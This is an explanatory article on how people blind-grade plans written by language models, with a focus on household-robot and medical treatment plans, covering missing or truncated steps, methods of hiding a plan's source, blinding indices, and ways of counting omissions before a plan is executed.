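# Blind human grading of AI-generated plans, and safeguards against executing incomplete ones

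## What a plan is, and what it means to grade one blind

In artificial intelligence, a plan is an ordered list of actions meant to achieve a stated goal. Programs have produced such lists since the early 1970s, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built an automated planner at SRI International, a research institute in California. Planners of that kind need a formal description of the world. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write a plan from a sentence of ordinary English, even for goals that have no formal description, such as tidying a flat or treating a tumour. Programs cannot judge the quality of many of these plans, so researchers ask people to grade them. They often use blind grading, in which the graders are not told who or what wrote each plan.

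### The parts of a plan

Suppose a household robot has the goal "bring a glass of milk". The person is on the sofa, the milk is in the fridge, the fridge door is closed and a clean glass stands on the counter. One plan has six steps:

1. Walk to the fridge.
2. Open the fridge.
3. Grab the milk.
4. Close the fridge.
5. Pour the milk into the glass.
6. Carry the glass to the person.

Each step is an action with preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, the robot must be standing at the fridge before it can open it. The effect is an open door, which is a precondition of grabbing the milk. The goal is a condition on the final state, in this case that the person has a glass of milk.

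*Large Language Models for Planning*, a survey by Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), gives the usual notation. *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *A* is the set of actions, and *T* is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. From an initial state *s*₀, a plan (*a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁) produces the states *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), and it solves the problem if the last state, *sₙ*, is a goal state. In the milk example, *n* is 6. In a simulator, a programmer has written *T*, but a real kitchen has no such function to consult, so a human grader has to use common sense to predict the next state.

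How detailed a plan's steps should be is a matter of convention. "Pour the milk" includes unscrewing the cap, and whether a plan should mention the cap depends on what the robot does without being told. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which language models wrote plans for VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open". The researchers assumed that a lower-level controller could carry out a step like "grab cup", and did not ask the models to plan how the arm should move.

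### Executable, complete, correct

A plan's executability, completeness and correctness are easy to confuse. A plan is executable if the robot can carry out each action given the state of the world at that step. It is complete if it contains every step the goal requires. It is correct if a grader judges that carrying it out would achieve the goal. Small changes to the milk plan show how these properties differ.

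| Change to the plan | What the robot does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No "open the fridge" | Reaches for the milk, meets a closed door, stops | Correct in outline, not executable |
| Ends at "grab the milk" | Stands at the open fridge holding the milk | Executable, incomplete |
| "Juice" in place of "milk" | Delivers a glass of juice | Executable, no gaps, wrong |

The juice plan is complete as a plan for fetching juice, but it is based on a misreading of the request, which adding steps will not fix.

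Huang and colleagues also separate executability from correctness, using two extreme cases. A program that sends the robot wandering around the house is highly executable but mostly incorrect. Instructions that one person writes for another are probably correct but often won't run, because people leave out steps like opening the fridge. A plan passed their executability test if the simulator recognised every action and object in it and no action violated its preconditions. In 2022, less than 8% of the largest GPT-3 model's unedited plans passed, although most of them read sensibly.

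The same paper points out that a test of executability favors short plans, because they have fewer preconditions to violate. A plan with no steps would always pass. Plans from GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, averaged about four steps, compared with nearly ten for GPT-3, and 39% of GPT-2's plans were executable. Most of those executable plans were copies of the example in the prompt and had nothing to do with the task.

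A plan whose every step can be executed may still fail to reach its goal, so the goal needs a separate check. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes both checks in a benchmark of household tasks. One program checks whether the simulator can execute every action, and another checks whether the goal holds afterwards. On 100 tasks in the BEHAVIOR simulator, the best model of that year, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote plans that ran to the end for 91% of the tasks and reached the goal for 81%. The scores are now dated, but the ten-point gap fairly illustrates how the two properties differ.

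### Steps missing from the middle and from the end

An omission is a required step missing from the plan. A truncated plan breaks off before its end, for example because the model reached its output length limit. Both leave steps out, but the two problems become apparent in different ways when a robot tries to follow the plan.

Omitting a step from the middle of a plan often leaves a later action's precondition unmet. Li and colleagues define a missing-step error this way, as when a robot tries to fetch an object from a box it has not opened. The failure is visible and occurs at a definite point. Truncation causes no such failure. Every action in the plan that ends with the milk in hand is possible when its turn comes, so a check of preconditions alone will pass the plan. Only a comparison with the goal shows that the milk never reaches the person on the sofa.

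Some of the plans in the appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper end before the task is done. For the task "Wash teeth", GPT-3, with each of its steps converted into an action that the simulator allows, produced a plan to go to the bathroom, switch on the tap, walk to the toothbrush and grab it, which leaves the teeth unbrushed and the tap running. The plan for "Wash dirty dishes" also ends too early, with the tap on and a plate in hand. This happened partly because the procedure ended a plan when no permitted action was close enough to what the model had proposed, and the simulator lacked some of the actions that the tasks needed. Human-written plans can also be incomplete. One in the same collection, for changing the sheets and pillow cases, consists only of finding a pillow, looking at it and grabbing it.

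A step missing from the middle of a plan can go unnoticed just as easily. If the robot never closes the fridge, it can still pour the milk and deliver it, but the food spoils overnight. Whether this counts as an omission depends on what the goal requires, and people seldom state everything they require. When Li and colleagues gave models the task "serve a meal", every model set the goal of chicken on the table, while the benchmark's goal was chicken on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and assume it will be on a plate.

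### Why people do the grading

The easiest way to grade is against an answer key, but this works badly for plans because a task usually has many good ones. A common measure of similarity, the longest common subsequence, counts the steps that two plans share in the same order and divides by the length of the longer plan. Suppose a second robot pours the milk before it closes the fridge. Its plan is as good as the original and shares five of six steps with it in order, so it scores 0.83. A third plan that leaves out "carry the glass to the person" also scores 0.83, although it fails to deliver the milk. Huang and colleagues measured the similarity between plans that different people had written for the same VirtualHome task, and the highest value they found was 0.489. They still used the measure where human grading would have been too much work, but called it only a proxy.

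When someone has fully specified a task, a program can check the final state and ignore the steps taken to reach it. BEHAVIOR states its goals formally, so a program can test for any arrangement of objects that satisfies them. According to Li and colleagues, a task in BEHAVIOR has on average more than 4,000 such arrangements of particular objects, since it may not matter which apple goes into which jar. Cao and colleagues describe similar checks for software agents, in which code inspects a website's database after the agent has finished. Programs called validators can also check a plan against explicit rules before it runs.

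Huang and colleagues tested their models on 88 tasks, including "Decorate it" and "Entertain". Neither of these has a final state that can be checked without asking for someone's opinion. Research plans are also hard to check, and checking them costs more. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write such plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, note that the ideal test would be to carry out the proposed experiments and look at the results. That is slow and expensive in machine learning, and they consider it infeasible in medicine. Their alternative builds on how supervisors find faults in a student's plan before anyone runs the experiment. This is a reasonable substitute, though the grader has to predict the results without seeing them.

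### What the grader does not know

In blind grading, the grader is not told whether a person or an AI system wrote the plan, or which AI system it was. Knowing the author could bias the grade. A grader may see a gap in a treatment plan as sensible brevity if a senior doctor wrote it, but as ignorance if a chatbot did. A grader who is enthusiastic about chatbots could have the opposite bias.

The word "blind" covers two arrangements, which support different conclusions. In one, the grader does not know whether a person or a machine wrote the plan, which requires human plans to mix in with the machine's. Huang and colleagues gave graders questionnaires that listed household plans in shuffled order, with no indication of their origin, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether each plan completed its task. *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning* compares recommendations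 from oncologists, ChatGPT and DeepSeek for 213 patients. The oncologists' recommendations received a mean score of 3.82, against 4.65 for ChatGPT and 4.91 for DeepSeek. Knowledge of who wrote each recommendation could easily have distorted this comparison between machines and doctors.

In the other arrangement, all the plans are AI-generated and the grader does not know which system wrote each one. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* had board-certified specialists at German university centres rate treatment plans from two medical systems and a general-purpose one, ChatGPT-5 Thinking. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had three engineers compare 40 pairs of plans and code for testing AI agents, with the two systems' work randomly labelled A and B. Graders in such studies may well know that all the work is AI-generated. If they distrust AI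 in general, they would mark all the systems down about equally, so the ranking could still be sound, but their scores would be a poor guide to whether any system matches a human expert.

### High-risk settings, and the decision to run a plan

The evidence on grading comes from household robots (mostly simulated), software agents, medical treatment and research planning. How much a grader needs to know varies widely across these fields. Judging a cancer treatment plan takes a specialist, but almost any adult can judge a plan for fetching milk, and Huang and colleagues recruited their graders on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

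The harm a mistake can do varies even more. A setting is high-risk if an error there can do serious or irreversible harm. Spilling milk does little harm, since someone can wipe the floor and pour another glass. But the same simulated household includes the task "Prepare pot of boiling water", and in a real kitchen a plan that ended after switching on the stove could start a fire. Cao and colleagues observe that robots' tasks in the physical world are often irreversible. They also describe a software example, the web agent WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict what a click would do, partly to avoid making changes to the live site that it could not reverse. Goel and colleagues call medical research a high-stakes domain for much the same reason, since one cannot learn there by trial and error.

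In such settings, the purpose of a grade matters. Most grading studies measure a planner by averaging grades across many of its plans, so errors about single plans partly cancel out. Goel and colleagues make this point about their own study, in which machine-learning experts compared plans from a model before and after training. They say that judgements about one pair of plans can be quite subjective, but that together they are significant evidence about which model is better. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the training worked, but in the other 30% the expert did not prefer the better planner's plan.

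An execution gate is a check that a plan must pass before any of it is carried out. Each check is a decision about one plan, so a planner's average score is not much help. If graders judge 95% of a planner's plans correct, and they are right, then on average 50 of its next 1,000 plans will fail, but we can't tell from the score which 50. A standard that works well for measurement can also be far too loose for a gate. In one analysis, Huang and colleagues counted a plan as correct if at least 70% of its graders accepted it. That is a sensible convention for comparing language models on household chores, but as a rule for releasing treatment plans, it would let through a plan that three in ten graders had rejected.

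## How the source of a plan is hidden from graders

Removing the author's name is seldom enough to hide who wrote a plan, because its length, layout and phrasing can reveal the author. The order in which graders receive a batch of plans can also reveal it. Researchers who want blind grades of treatment plans or research ideas therefore prepare the material in several steps before grading.

### From collection to unsealing

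Hiding a plan's source starts with collecting plans for the same tasks from every source, and each source should get the same information and request. Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, using treatment plans for people who have a distressing preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in their appearance. Each plan lists ten situations the patient fears, ordered by difficulty, for the patient to face in turn. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 descriptions of 72 invented patients and gave specialists 18 of the same descriptions. The specialists did not know their plans would be compared with an AI system's, so they had no reason to make a special effort. The comparison was still not quite equal, because another specialist refined the human plans, but not GPT-5's, before grading.

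Next, researchers remove names and anything else that states the source outright. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" from ChatGPT's answers to hospital doctors' questions about drugs.

Researchers then make the format and length of the texts match, either by editing them or by asking every source for the same format. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing from psychological advice by GPT-4. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) relabelled the headings of published research abstracts to match the ones they had asked three AI models to use. They also told the models to write 230 to 250 words. The models exceeded the limit in 35 of 45 abstracts, and the researchers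 left those as they were.

Each text then gets a random code, and someone who does no grading should keep the key. The order must also be random. If the AI system's plan always came second, a grader who recognised one AI plan could identify all the others. Hack and colleagues also kept the four versions of each abstract apart in the sequence, which made direct comparison harder.

Graders work separately so that one person's hunch about a source cannot spread to the others. The researchers match codes to sources only after all the scores are in. Jonathan and colleagues also hid the involvement of an AI system, so their three graders had no reason to look for signs of one. They told the graders that trainees had written the plans, and revealed GPT-5's role after the last rating.

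### The breast cancer study

*Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning* describes a study that used most of this routine on real cases. The 213 patients were women who began treatment at a hospital in Inner Mongolia, China, between January 2022 and October 2024. Their cancers ranged from stage I (24 patients) to stage IV (44 patients), when the disease has spread to other organs. For each woman, the researchers copied out the plan her oncologist had chosen at the time. In October 2025, they gave an anonymous summary of her case to DeepSeek V3.1 and ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and asked each for a plan covering drugs, doses, treatment cycles, surgery, radiotherapy and precautions.

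Each patient had three plans. The researchers removed each plan's source, numbered the plans at random and gave them in random order to three oncologists, each with more than 15 years in practice. The oncologists scored every plan from 1 (infeasible) to 5 (fully consistent with clinical judgement). If any two scores for a plan differed by more than two points, all three oncologists met and agreed on a score.

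DeepSeek's average score was 1.09 points higher than the oncologists' (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.19). The oncologists scored lowest at every stage. DeepSeek also scored higher than ChatGPT at stages I to III, but the two were level at stage IV. The oncologists' plans still had a median score of 4, which on this scale means "mostly consistent" with clinical judgement.

Blinding could not make the comparison fair to the doctors. The reviewers applied 2025 guidelines to plans that the doctors had made between 2022 and 2024. The case summaries also left out drug availability, insurance coverage and what the patient could afford, all of which the doctors had to consider. The researchers accept that the AI systems' lead reflects agreement with guidelines, not how workable the plans were.

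It is also unclear how well the reviewers were blinded. The researchers report no attempt to equalise the length of the plans, no test of whether reviewers could guess the sources and no statistic for agreement between reviewers. The AI systems had been asked for precautions, and the score took account of "completeness of supportive care and risk warnings", which a doctor writing in a hospital record may not spell out. These details could have hinted at a plan's source, and so could the choice of drugs. The two AI plans agreed at least on the core types of drug in 74% of cases, while DeepSeek's plan agreed that closely with the oncologist's in 24% and ChatGPT's in 23%. A reviewer who looked at all three plans for a patient could often have picked out the doctor's as the odd one.

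The paper's discussion section claims high agreement between AI systems and clinicians in early disease, above 95% at stage I. But in the results, neither system's plan matched the doctor's that closely for any stage I patient. Agreement reached 60% for only one of 24 patients with ChatGPT and three of 24 with DeepSeek.

### Studies that hide only the model

In *Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)*, Abudari, Abu-abbas and colleagues (2025) built an instrument for scoring nursing care plans, which set out a patient's assessment, diagnoses, goals and nursing actions. To test it, they gave eight AI models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, the same eight case descriptions and one standard prompt. They saved the 64 plans in a standard text format under random codes. Twenty-three nursing experts scored the plans in their own specialties over two weeks and were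 told not to discuss them.

Average scores ranged from 2.99 for Microsoft Copilot to 3.44 for the paid version of PopAI, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the overall test found no significant difference between the models. The same experts had earlier vetted the instrument, which is for assessing AI-generated documentation, so they almost certainly knew that machines wrote the plans. They graded no plans written by nurses, so the scores cannot be used to compare the models with people.

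For some questions, it is enough to hide which model wrote a plan. Mijares, Bisch and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant*, asked two dermatologists to score plans for 87 skin cases without knowing whether a specialised system, Dermflow, or the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4 had written them. Both systems had received the correct diagnosis and the same patient history. Their overall scores did not differ significantly, but both scored lower on darker skin. Dermflow's average fell from 4.20 for the lightest group to 3.47 for the darkest. General distrust of AI would not explain why scores were lower for darker skin.

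### What a label does to a grade

The case for blinding rests on experiments in which researchers change only the stated source of a text. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four replies to medical questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. Some participants read that the replies came from a doctor, some from an AI system, and some from both working together. ChatGPT had actually drafted all four replies, and a doctor had edited them.

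People who believed that a doctor alone was responsible rated the replies as more reliable and more empathetic. They were also more willing to follow the advice in the second of the two experiments, which added that question. Ratings were no higher when the label named a doctor alongside AI than when it named AI alone. The label did not affect how easy people found the replies to understand, so those told that AI was involved had not simply marked everything down. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor as slightly less competent even if the doctor used AI only for administration. A study of plans that doctors write with AI help should therefore hide that help from graders as well.

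The effects are small. In the first experiment by Reis and colleagues, the gap in rated reliability between replies labelled as a doctor's and replies labelled as AI-generated was 0.28 standard deviations. A bias of that size could change the result when a human and an AI planner score closely, but it could not explain the result of the breast cancer study, where it would have worked against the winners. The participants in the Reis experiment were members of the public reading short replies, so specialists grading whole plans may react differently.

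In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) gave 145 medical students 40 practice questions, half written by a lecturer and half by ChatGPT, and mislabeled half of each set. A ChatGPT label cut the odds of a higher rating for wording by 43%, regardless of who had written the question. But the questions with that label came in the second block of the test, so fatigue may account for part of the drop.

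Graders can still form their own beliefs about who wrote a text when its label is removed. Franke Föyen and colleagues asked 43 clinicians, nearly all of them psychologists, to compare GPT-4's advice with replies that experts had published in a Swedish newspaper. The clinicians could not tell the two apart, and only 45% of their guesses were right. Yet they gave replies they believed an expert had written an average of 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for replies they believed AI had written. The researchers interpret this as a bias in favour of experts, but the influence could equally run the other way, since a clinician who finds a reply poor may conclude that AI wrote it. The label experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the label.

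### How the source shows through

Krichevsky and colleagues removed telltale sentences, shuffled the order and marked the answers A and B, but their three graders still identified ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. Length alone would have helped them a great deal, since the median answer was 186 words from ChatGPT and 77 from a doctor. The researchers did not test which features gave ChatGPT away, but they suggest that clinical depth, linguistic style and the graders' own experience of chatbots may also have played a part. In an early study of abstracts, cited by Hack and colleagues, reviewers relied mostly on vagueness and formulaic phrasing.

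The ChatGPT answers in the drug study date from 2023, and more recent systems seem harder to spot. Jonathan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which graders recognised GPT-4's ten-step plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder between 67% and 94% of the time. When GPT-5 wrote plans for body dysmorphic disorder, graders were right in 17 of 54 attempts. Both the model and the disorder differed between the two studies, so the newer model may not fully explain the drop.

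### Asking graders to guess

To find out whether blinding worked, researchers can ask graders who they think wrote each plan once the scoring is over. The Bang blinding index, which comes from clinical trials and takes its name from the statistician Heejung Bang, turns the guesses about one source into a single number:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

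An index of 1 means every guess was right, −1 means every guess was wrong, and random guessing gives 0. Suppose 60 graders each judge an AI-generated plan, and 36 answer "AI", 12 answer "human" and 12 answer "don't know". The index is (36 − 12) / 60 = 0.4. We would expect this result if 24 graders knew the answer, 24 guessed at random and 12 answered "don't know". Researchers generally accept 0.30 or less as successful blinding, according to *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment. By that convention, blinding in the example partly failed.

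An index for one source can mislead, though, as *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) explains. Some graders may answer "AI" most of the time, whatever they read. The table extends the example with two possible sets of answers about human plans.

| Plans | "AI" | "Human" | "Don't know" | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the AI system | 36 | 12 | 12 | 0.4 |
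| By people, if graders can tell | 12 | 36 | 12 | 0.4 |
| By people, if graders just favour "AI" | 36 | 12 | 12 | −0.4 |

Petroff and colleagues propose a simpler measure. Applied to plans, it is the share of AI plans that graders call "AI" minus the share of human plans they call "AI". With the "don't know" answers split evenly, it comes to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if graders can tell AI plans from human ones, and 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 if they merely favour the answer "AI".

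In the abstracts study, eight urologists labelled 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's abstracts as AI-written, but also 37.6% of the human ones. The 40% alone would look worse than chance, but because the two rates are so close, Claude scores 0.02 on the simpler measure, which is almost perfect blinding. The urologists labelled 56.8% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-written, which gives a score of 0.19. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

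The Bang index can be misleading when many graders answer "don't know". If 15 of 100 graders guess correctly and the other 85 say they don't know, the index is only 0.15, which suggests that blinding worked, even though everyone who guessed was right. The number of "don't know" answers also depends on how researchers ask the question. In one heart trial that Petroff and colleagues describe, 29% of patients at one hospital answered "I don't know", compared with 72% at another. They recommend removing the option so that everyone has to choose.

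A strongly negative score doesn't show that blinding succeeded either. Graders gave 17 right and 37 wrong answers about the source of GPT-5's treatment plans, for a score of (17 − 37) / 54 = −0.37. Graders who are wrong that often may be noticing a real difference but attributing it to the wrong source, in which case any prejudice would affect the wrong plans. Most of the shortfall came from one of the three graders, and the AI plan always appeared at the top of the screen, so the score is weak evidence of anything beyond the graders' failure to identify GPT-5's plans.

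A high rate of correct guesses about the source can also result from bad answers, which better disguise would not fix. In the drug study, one of ChatGPT's answers described Actrapid, which is insulin, as a painkiller. A grader who notices such a mistake may well infer that a chatbot made it. Asking graders for their reasons, as Hack and colleagues did, gives some indication of whether the style or the substance revealed the source.

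### What uniform formatting costs

Some features that reveal a plan's source, such as length, are also part of its quality. Krichevsky and colleagues counted brevity as a merit, so it was fair for ChatGPT's long answers to lose marks. If the researchers had cut a typical answer from 186 words to 77, the graders would have been marking the editing as well as ChatGPT's work.

Editing is even riskier with plans. An editor who shortens a twelve-step plan to ten steps may delete one that the goal requires, and an editor who fills out a short plan may add a step that its author forgot. In both cases, a grade for completeness would partly measure the editing. Layout can matter too, because numbered steps help whoever carries out the plan, and running them together to match a doctor's notes removes that advantage.

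Setting the format in the original request does less damage, but it still limits what a study can show. Jonathan and colleagues asked every source for ten steps, so their study cannot show whether GPT-5 would have chosen a suitable number by itself. They also told graders not to mark a plan down for how many suggestions it had. That was reasonable for comparing the quality of exercises, but a study of missing steps would do better to standardise headings and numbering without changing the steps, and to publish graders' guesses about the source next to their scores, even if some graders recognise it.

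### A plausible plan stays plausible

Blinding keeps graders from judging a plan by its author, but fluent writing can still persuade them. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) reported that people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse instead of AI, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. Replacing the source with a random code therefore doesn't make a wrong treatment plan sound less plausible.

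Catching the error depends on what the grader knows and notices. The three graders in the drug study read the same 70 answers from ChatGPT. A specialist with 23 years' experience found factual errors in 39 of them, a doctor with one year's experience in 32, and a doctor with four years' experience in 23. The doctor with four years' experience found no errors in at least 16 of the answers the specialist flagged.

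## What graders are asked, and the missing steps they overlook

How many missing steps graders find depends partly on the question they have to answer. Graders asked whether the milk plan would work without "open the fridge" may well say yes, because people open fridges without thinking about it, but they will find the gap within seconds if they have to tick off six required steps. Researchers have used five main forms of question, and graders can overlook a missing step with any of them.

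| Form of question | What the answer captures | How a missing step can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: would these steps achieve the goal? | A verdict on the whole plan | The grader fills in the step without noticing |
| Rating on a scale, such as 1 to 5 | How good the plan is overall | Good steps elsewhere make up for it |
| Choice between two plans | Which plan is better | Both plans lack the same step |
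| Rubric with a separate score for each criterion | Where the plan is strong or weak | No criterion covers the step |
| Count of missing and unneeded items against a reference plan | The number and kind of errors | The reference plan lacks the step too |

### A yes-or-no question about household plans

Huang and colleagues used the yes-or-no form in their 2022 study, with ten graders for each method's plans. The graders had to decide whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario". The researchers told them there were no correct answers and asked them to go by their first intuition. Graders could scroll through the questions to settle on a standard, which they then had to apply throughout. The researchers also warned them that restating a task does not complete it.

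| Source of the plans | "Yes" answers | Executable in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, in its own words | 77.86% | 7.79% |
| People | 70.05% | 100% |
| GPT-3, with each step converted into a permitted action | 66.13% | 73.05% |
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 29.25% | 39.40% |

Graders approved of GPT-3's plans more than the human ones by eight percentage points, though hardly any of GPT-3's plans could be executed. The gap could be due to chance, since the standard errors across graders were 6.4 and 5.4 percentage points.

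These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still instructive because the people were at a disadvantage. They wrote their plans in a graphical programming tool that offered only the simulator's 42 actions, while GPT-3 could write any action. "Vacuum" wasn't one of the 42, so the person who planned that task had the robot find the vacuum cleaner, switch it on and switch it off again. In GPT-3's plan, the robot grabs the vacuum cleaner, sits down on a chair and then follows a single instruction, "vacuum". The plan never has the robot switch the machine on, but a grader who reads "vacuum" can imagine the whole job.

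Huang and colleagues cite a check by the simulator's creators, who found all the necessary steps in only 64 of 100 randomly chosen human plans. Yet *VirtualHome* (2018), the paper that introduced the simulator, states that these plans include every step a robot needs, even those that people leave out when they describe a chore. Huang and colleagues' study included no group of people who could write as they pleased, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 planned better than such people.

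### Steps that graders fill in themselves

Huang and colleagues found that many of GPT-2's plans skipped common-sense actions or merely reworded the task. For "Go to sleep", the entire plan was "Go to bed". Graders sometimes marked such plans correct. The researchers suggest that people may ignore common-sense actions when they judge a plan, and so not notice when these are missing. If so, GPT-2's score of 29% was too high.

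This explanation comes from reading the plans, not from an experiment, and the researchers do not report how often it happened. The wording of the question probably made it more likely, because the fridge is surely already open in some reasonable scenario, and a grader who goes by first intuition will not follow the robot from step to step.

Whether a plan seems complete also depends on who the grader imagines carrying it out. A tired adult needs only the instruction "go to bed", but a household robot needs to be told to walk to the bedroom, find the bed and lie down. The graders' instructions did not mention a robot. Graders would probably catch more omissions if the yes-or-no question specified who or what will execute the plan and asked them to assume that nothing happens unless the plan includes it.

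Graders did notice some gaps. Their approval of GPT-3's plans fell from 78% to 66% after the plans were converted into permitted actions, and Huang and colleagues found two main sources of error. The conversion handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" poorly, and some plans, like the one for "Wash teeth", ended too early. Graders are more likely to notice that a plan leaves out brushing altogether than that it leaves out opening the fridge.

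### Ratings, preferences and majority votes

A rating scale lets graders express a doubt without rejecting the plan, but a single score doesn't separate omissions from other faults. In the breast cancer study, a reader can't tell from a score of 4 out of 5 whether the plan lost a point for a missing drug or a wrong dose.

Splitting the judgement into several questions helps. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which evaluated AMIE, a medical research system from Google. Patient actors played each of 100 invented cases twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors. Each case ran over three visits, and after each visit AMIE or the doctor submitted a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up.

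Three specialists graded each plan on 15 criteria without knowing its source. Nine were yes-or-no questions, and six used scales on which the top two options counted as favourable. The researchers combined the three ratings by majority vote for the yes-or-no questions and by median for the scales. The table gives the percentage of cases with a favourable result for AMIE and then for the doctors.

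| Criterion | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| Treatments appropriate | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Tests precise enough | 98 / 87 | 99 / 82 | 98 / 82 |

The doctors did not score significantly higher on any criterion. They could consult the British guidelines that the cases followed, but may have been at some disadvantage because they practised in Canada and India. The cases also had definite answers, which real cases often lack.

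AMIE's largest lead was in the precision of its treatments, which is closely related to completeness. "Prescribe an antibiotic" omits the drug's name, the dose and the length of the course, all of which a patient needs. Separate criteria also help show where the doctors fell short. At the second visit, the specialists judged the doctors' treatments appropriate in only 62% of cases, yet 91% of the doctors' plans avoided inappropriate treatments. Inappropriate treatments can therefore explain only part of the shortfall, and missing or vague treatments are a likely cause of the rest.

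Follow-up is easy to leave out of a plan, but AMIE and the doctors differed little on it. At the second visit, all of AMIE's plans and 97% of the doctors' made appropriate recommendations for it. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but three cases in 100 could easily be chance.

The way the researchers combined ratings could still have hidden omissions. On a five-point scale, counting 4 and 5 alike as favourable conceals any omission that cost a plan one point. A majority vote also discards an omission that only one specialist noticed. Suppose each of three graders has a 40% chance of noticing a missing step, independently of the others:

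- At least one grader notices: 1 − 0.6³ = 78%
- At least two graders notice: 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

In this example, a majority of three graders finds the omission less often than a single grader would. Majority votes make sense for matters of opinion, but a plan that lacks a required step is incomplete even if only one of the three graders can name that step.

Liévin and colleagues also converted ratings of ten aspects of care, such as monitoring and adjusting the plan, into preferences between AMIE and the doctor. Specialists rated all ten aspects and patient actors rated seven, at each of three visits, which gave 51 sets of comparisons. Across these sets, the median share of cases was 49% for ties, 47% for AMIE wins and 7% for doctor wins.

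A tie can mean that two plans are equally good or that both lack the same step. Asking graders to choose directly between two plans also doesn't reveal whether both lack a step. The machine-learning experts in the study by Goel and colleagues could prefer one research plan to another even if neither would have worked.

### Counting missing drugs

Graders can count errors against a reference plan instead of relying on an overall impression. Mondal, Naskar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Safety of Large Language Models*, used this method for 50 people with type 2 diabetes from a private practice in West Bengal, India. GPT-4, now an old model, and three doctors each wrote a plan for every patient. Two of the researchers prepared reference plans from American guidelines. A third compared each plan with the reference and counted missing drugs, unnecessary drugs and wrong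 doses.

GPT-4's plans lacked an average of 1.76 drugs, compared with 1.15 for the doctors' plans. They also contained fewer unnecessary drugs, 0.40 against 0.68. Both differences were statistically significant, while the difference in wrong doses (0.86 against 0.74) was not. The researchers then combined the three counts:

error score = (missing drugs + unnecessary drugs + wrong doses) / (drugs the patient already takes + 1)

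GPT-4 averaged 0.46 on this score and the doctors 0.41, not a significant difference. GPT-4's extra omissions and the doctors' extra drugs partly cancelled out, so the combined score does not show that GPT-4's plans were less complete. The division also makes an omission count for less in patients who take more drugs. One missing drug adds 1 to the score of a patient who takes no drugs yet, but only 0.2 for a patient on four drugs, who may well be sicker.

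The paper also reports intraclass correlations, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect. They were 0.672 for completeness, 0.512 for necessity and 0.588 for dose. These figures measure consistency between the three doctors who wrote the plans, not between graders. One researcher did all the scoring, so we don't know whether a second scorer would have counted the same omissions. The paper does not mention hiding the source of the plans from that researcher.

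Counting omissions reveals only the kinds being counted. In one case, GPT-4's plan did not refer a patient with deteriorating kidney function to a kidney specialist. This could do serious harm, but it did not affect the error score, which covered only drugs. The researchers found the omission because they looked at referrals separately.

They also found safety problems in eight of GPT-4's 50 plans. One plan continued saxagliptin, a diabetes drug that was unsafe for the patient, who had heart failure. The plan omitted the step "stop saxagliptin", but a scorer who counts drugs would presumably record an unnecessary drug instead.

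### Weighing omissions by the harm they could do

In a simple count of missing items, omitting a vitamin counts as much as omitting insulin. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each error by its possible harm. Its benchmark has 100 cases, based on questions doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and 4,249 possible actions for those cases, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

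If an action is rated 7 or higher, a good plan should include it, and leaving it out is an error of omission. If it is rated 3 or lower, including it is an error of commission. For ratings in between, neither is an error. An error is more severe the further the rating is from 5, so leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe omission. The researchers treated an error as severe only if all three doctors had rated it severe.

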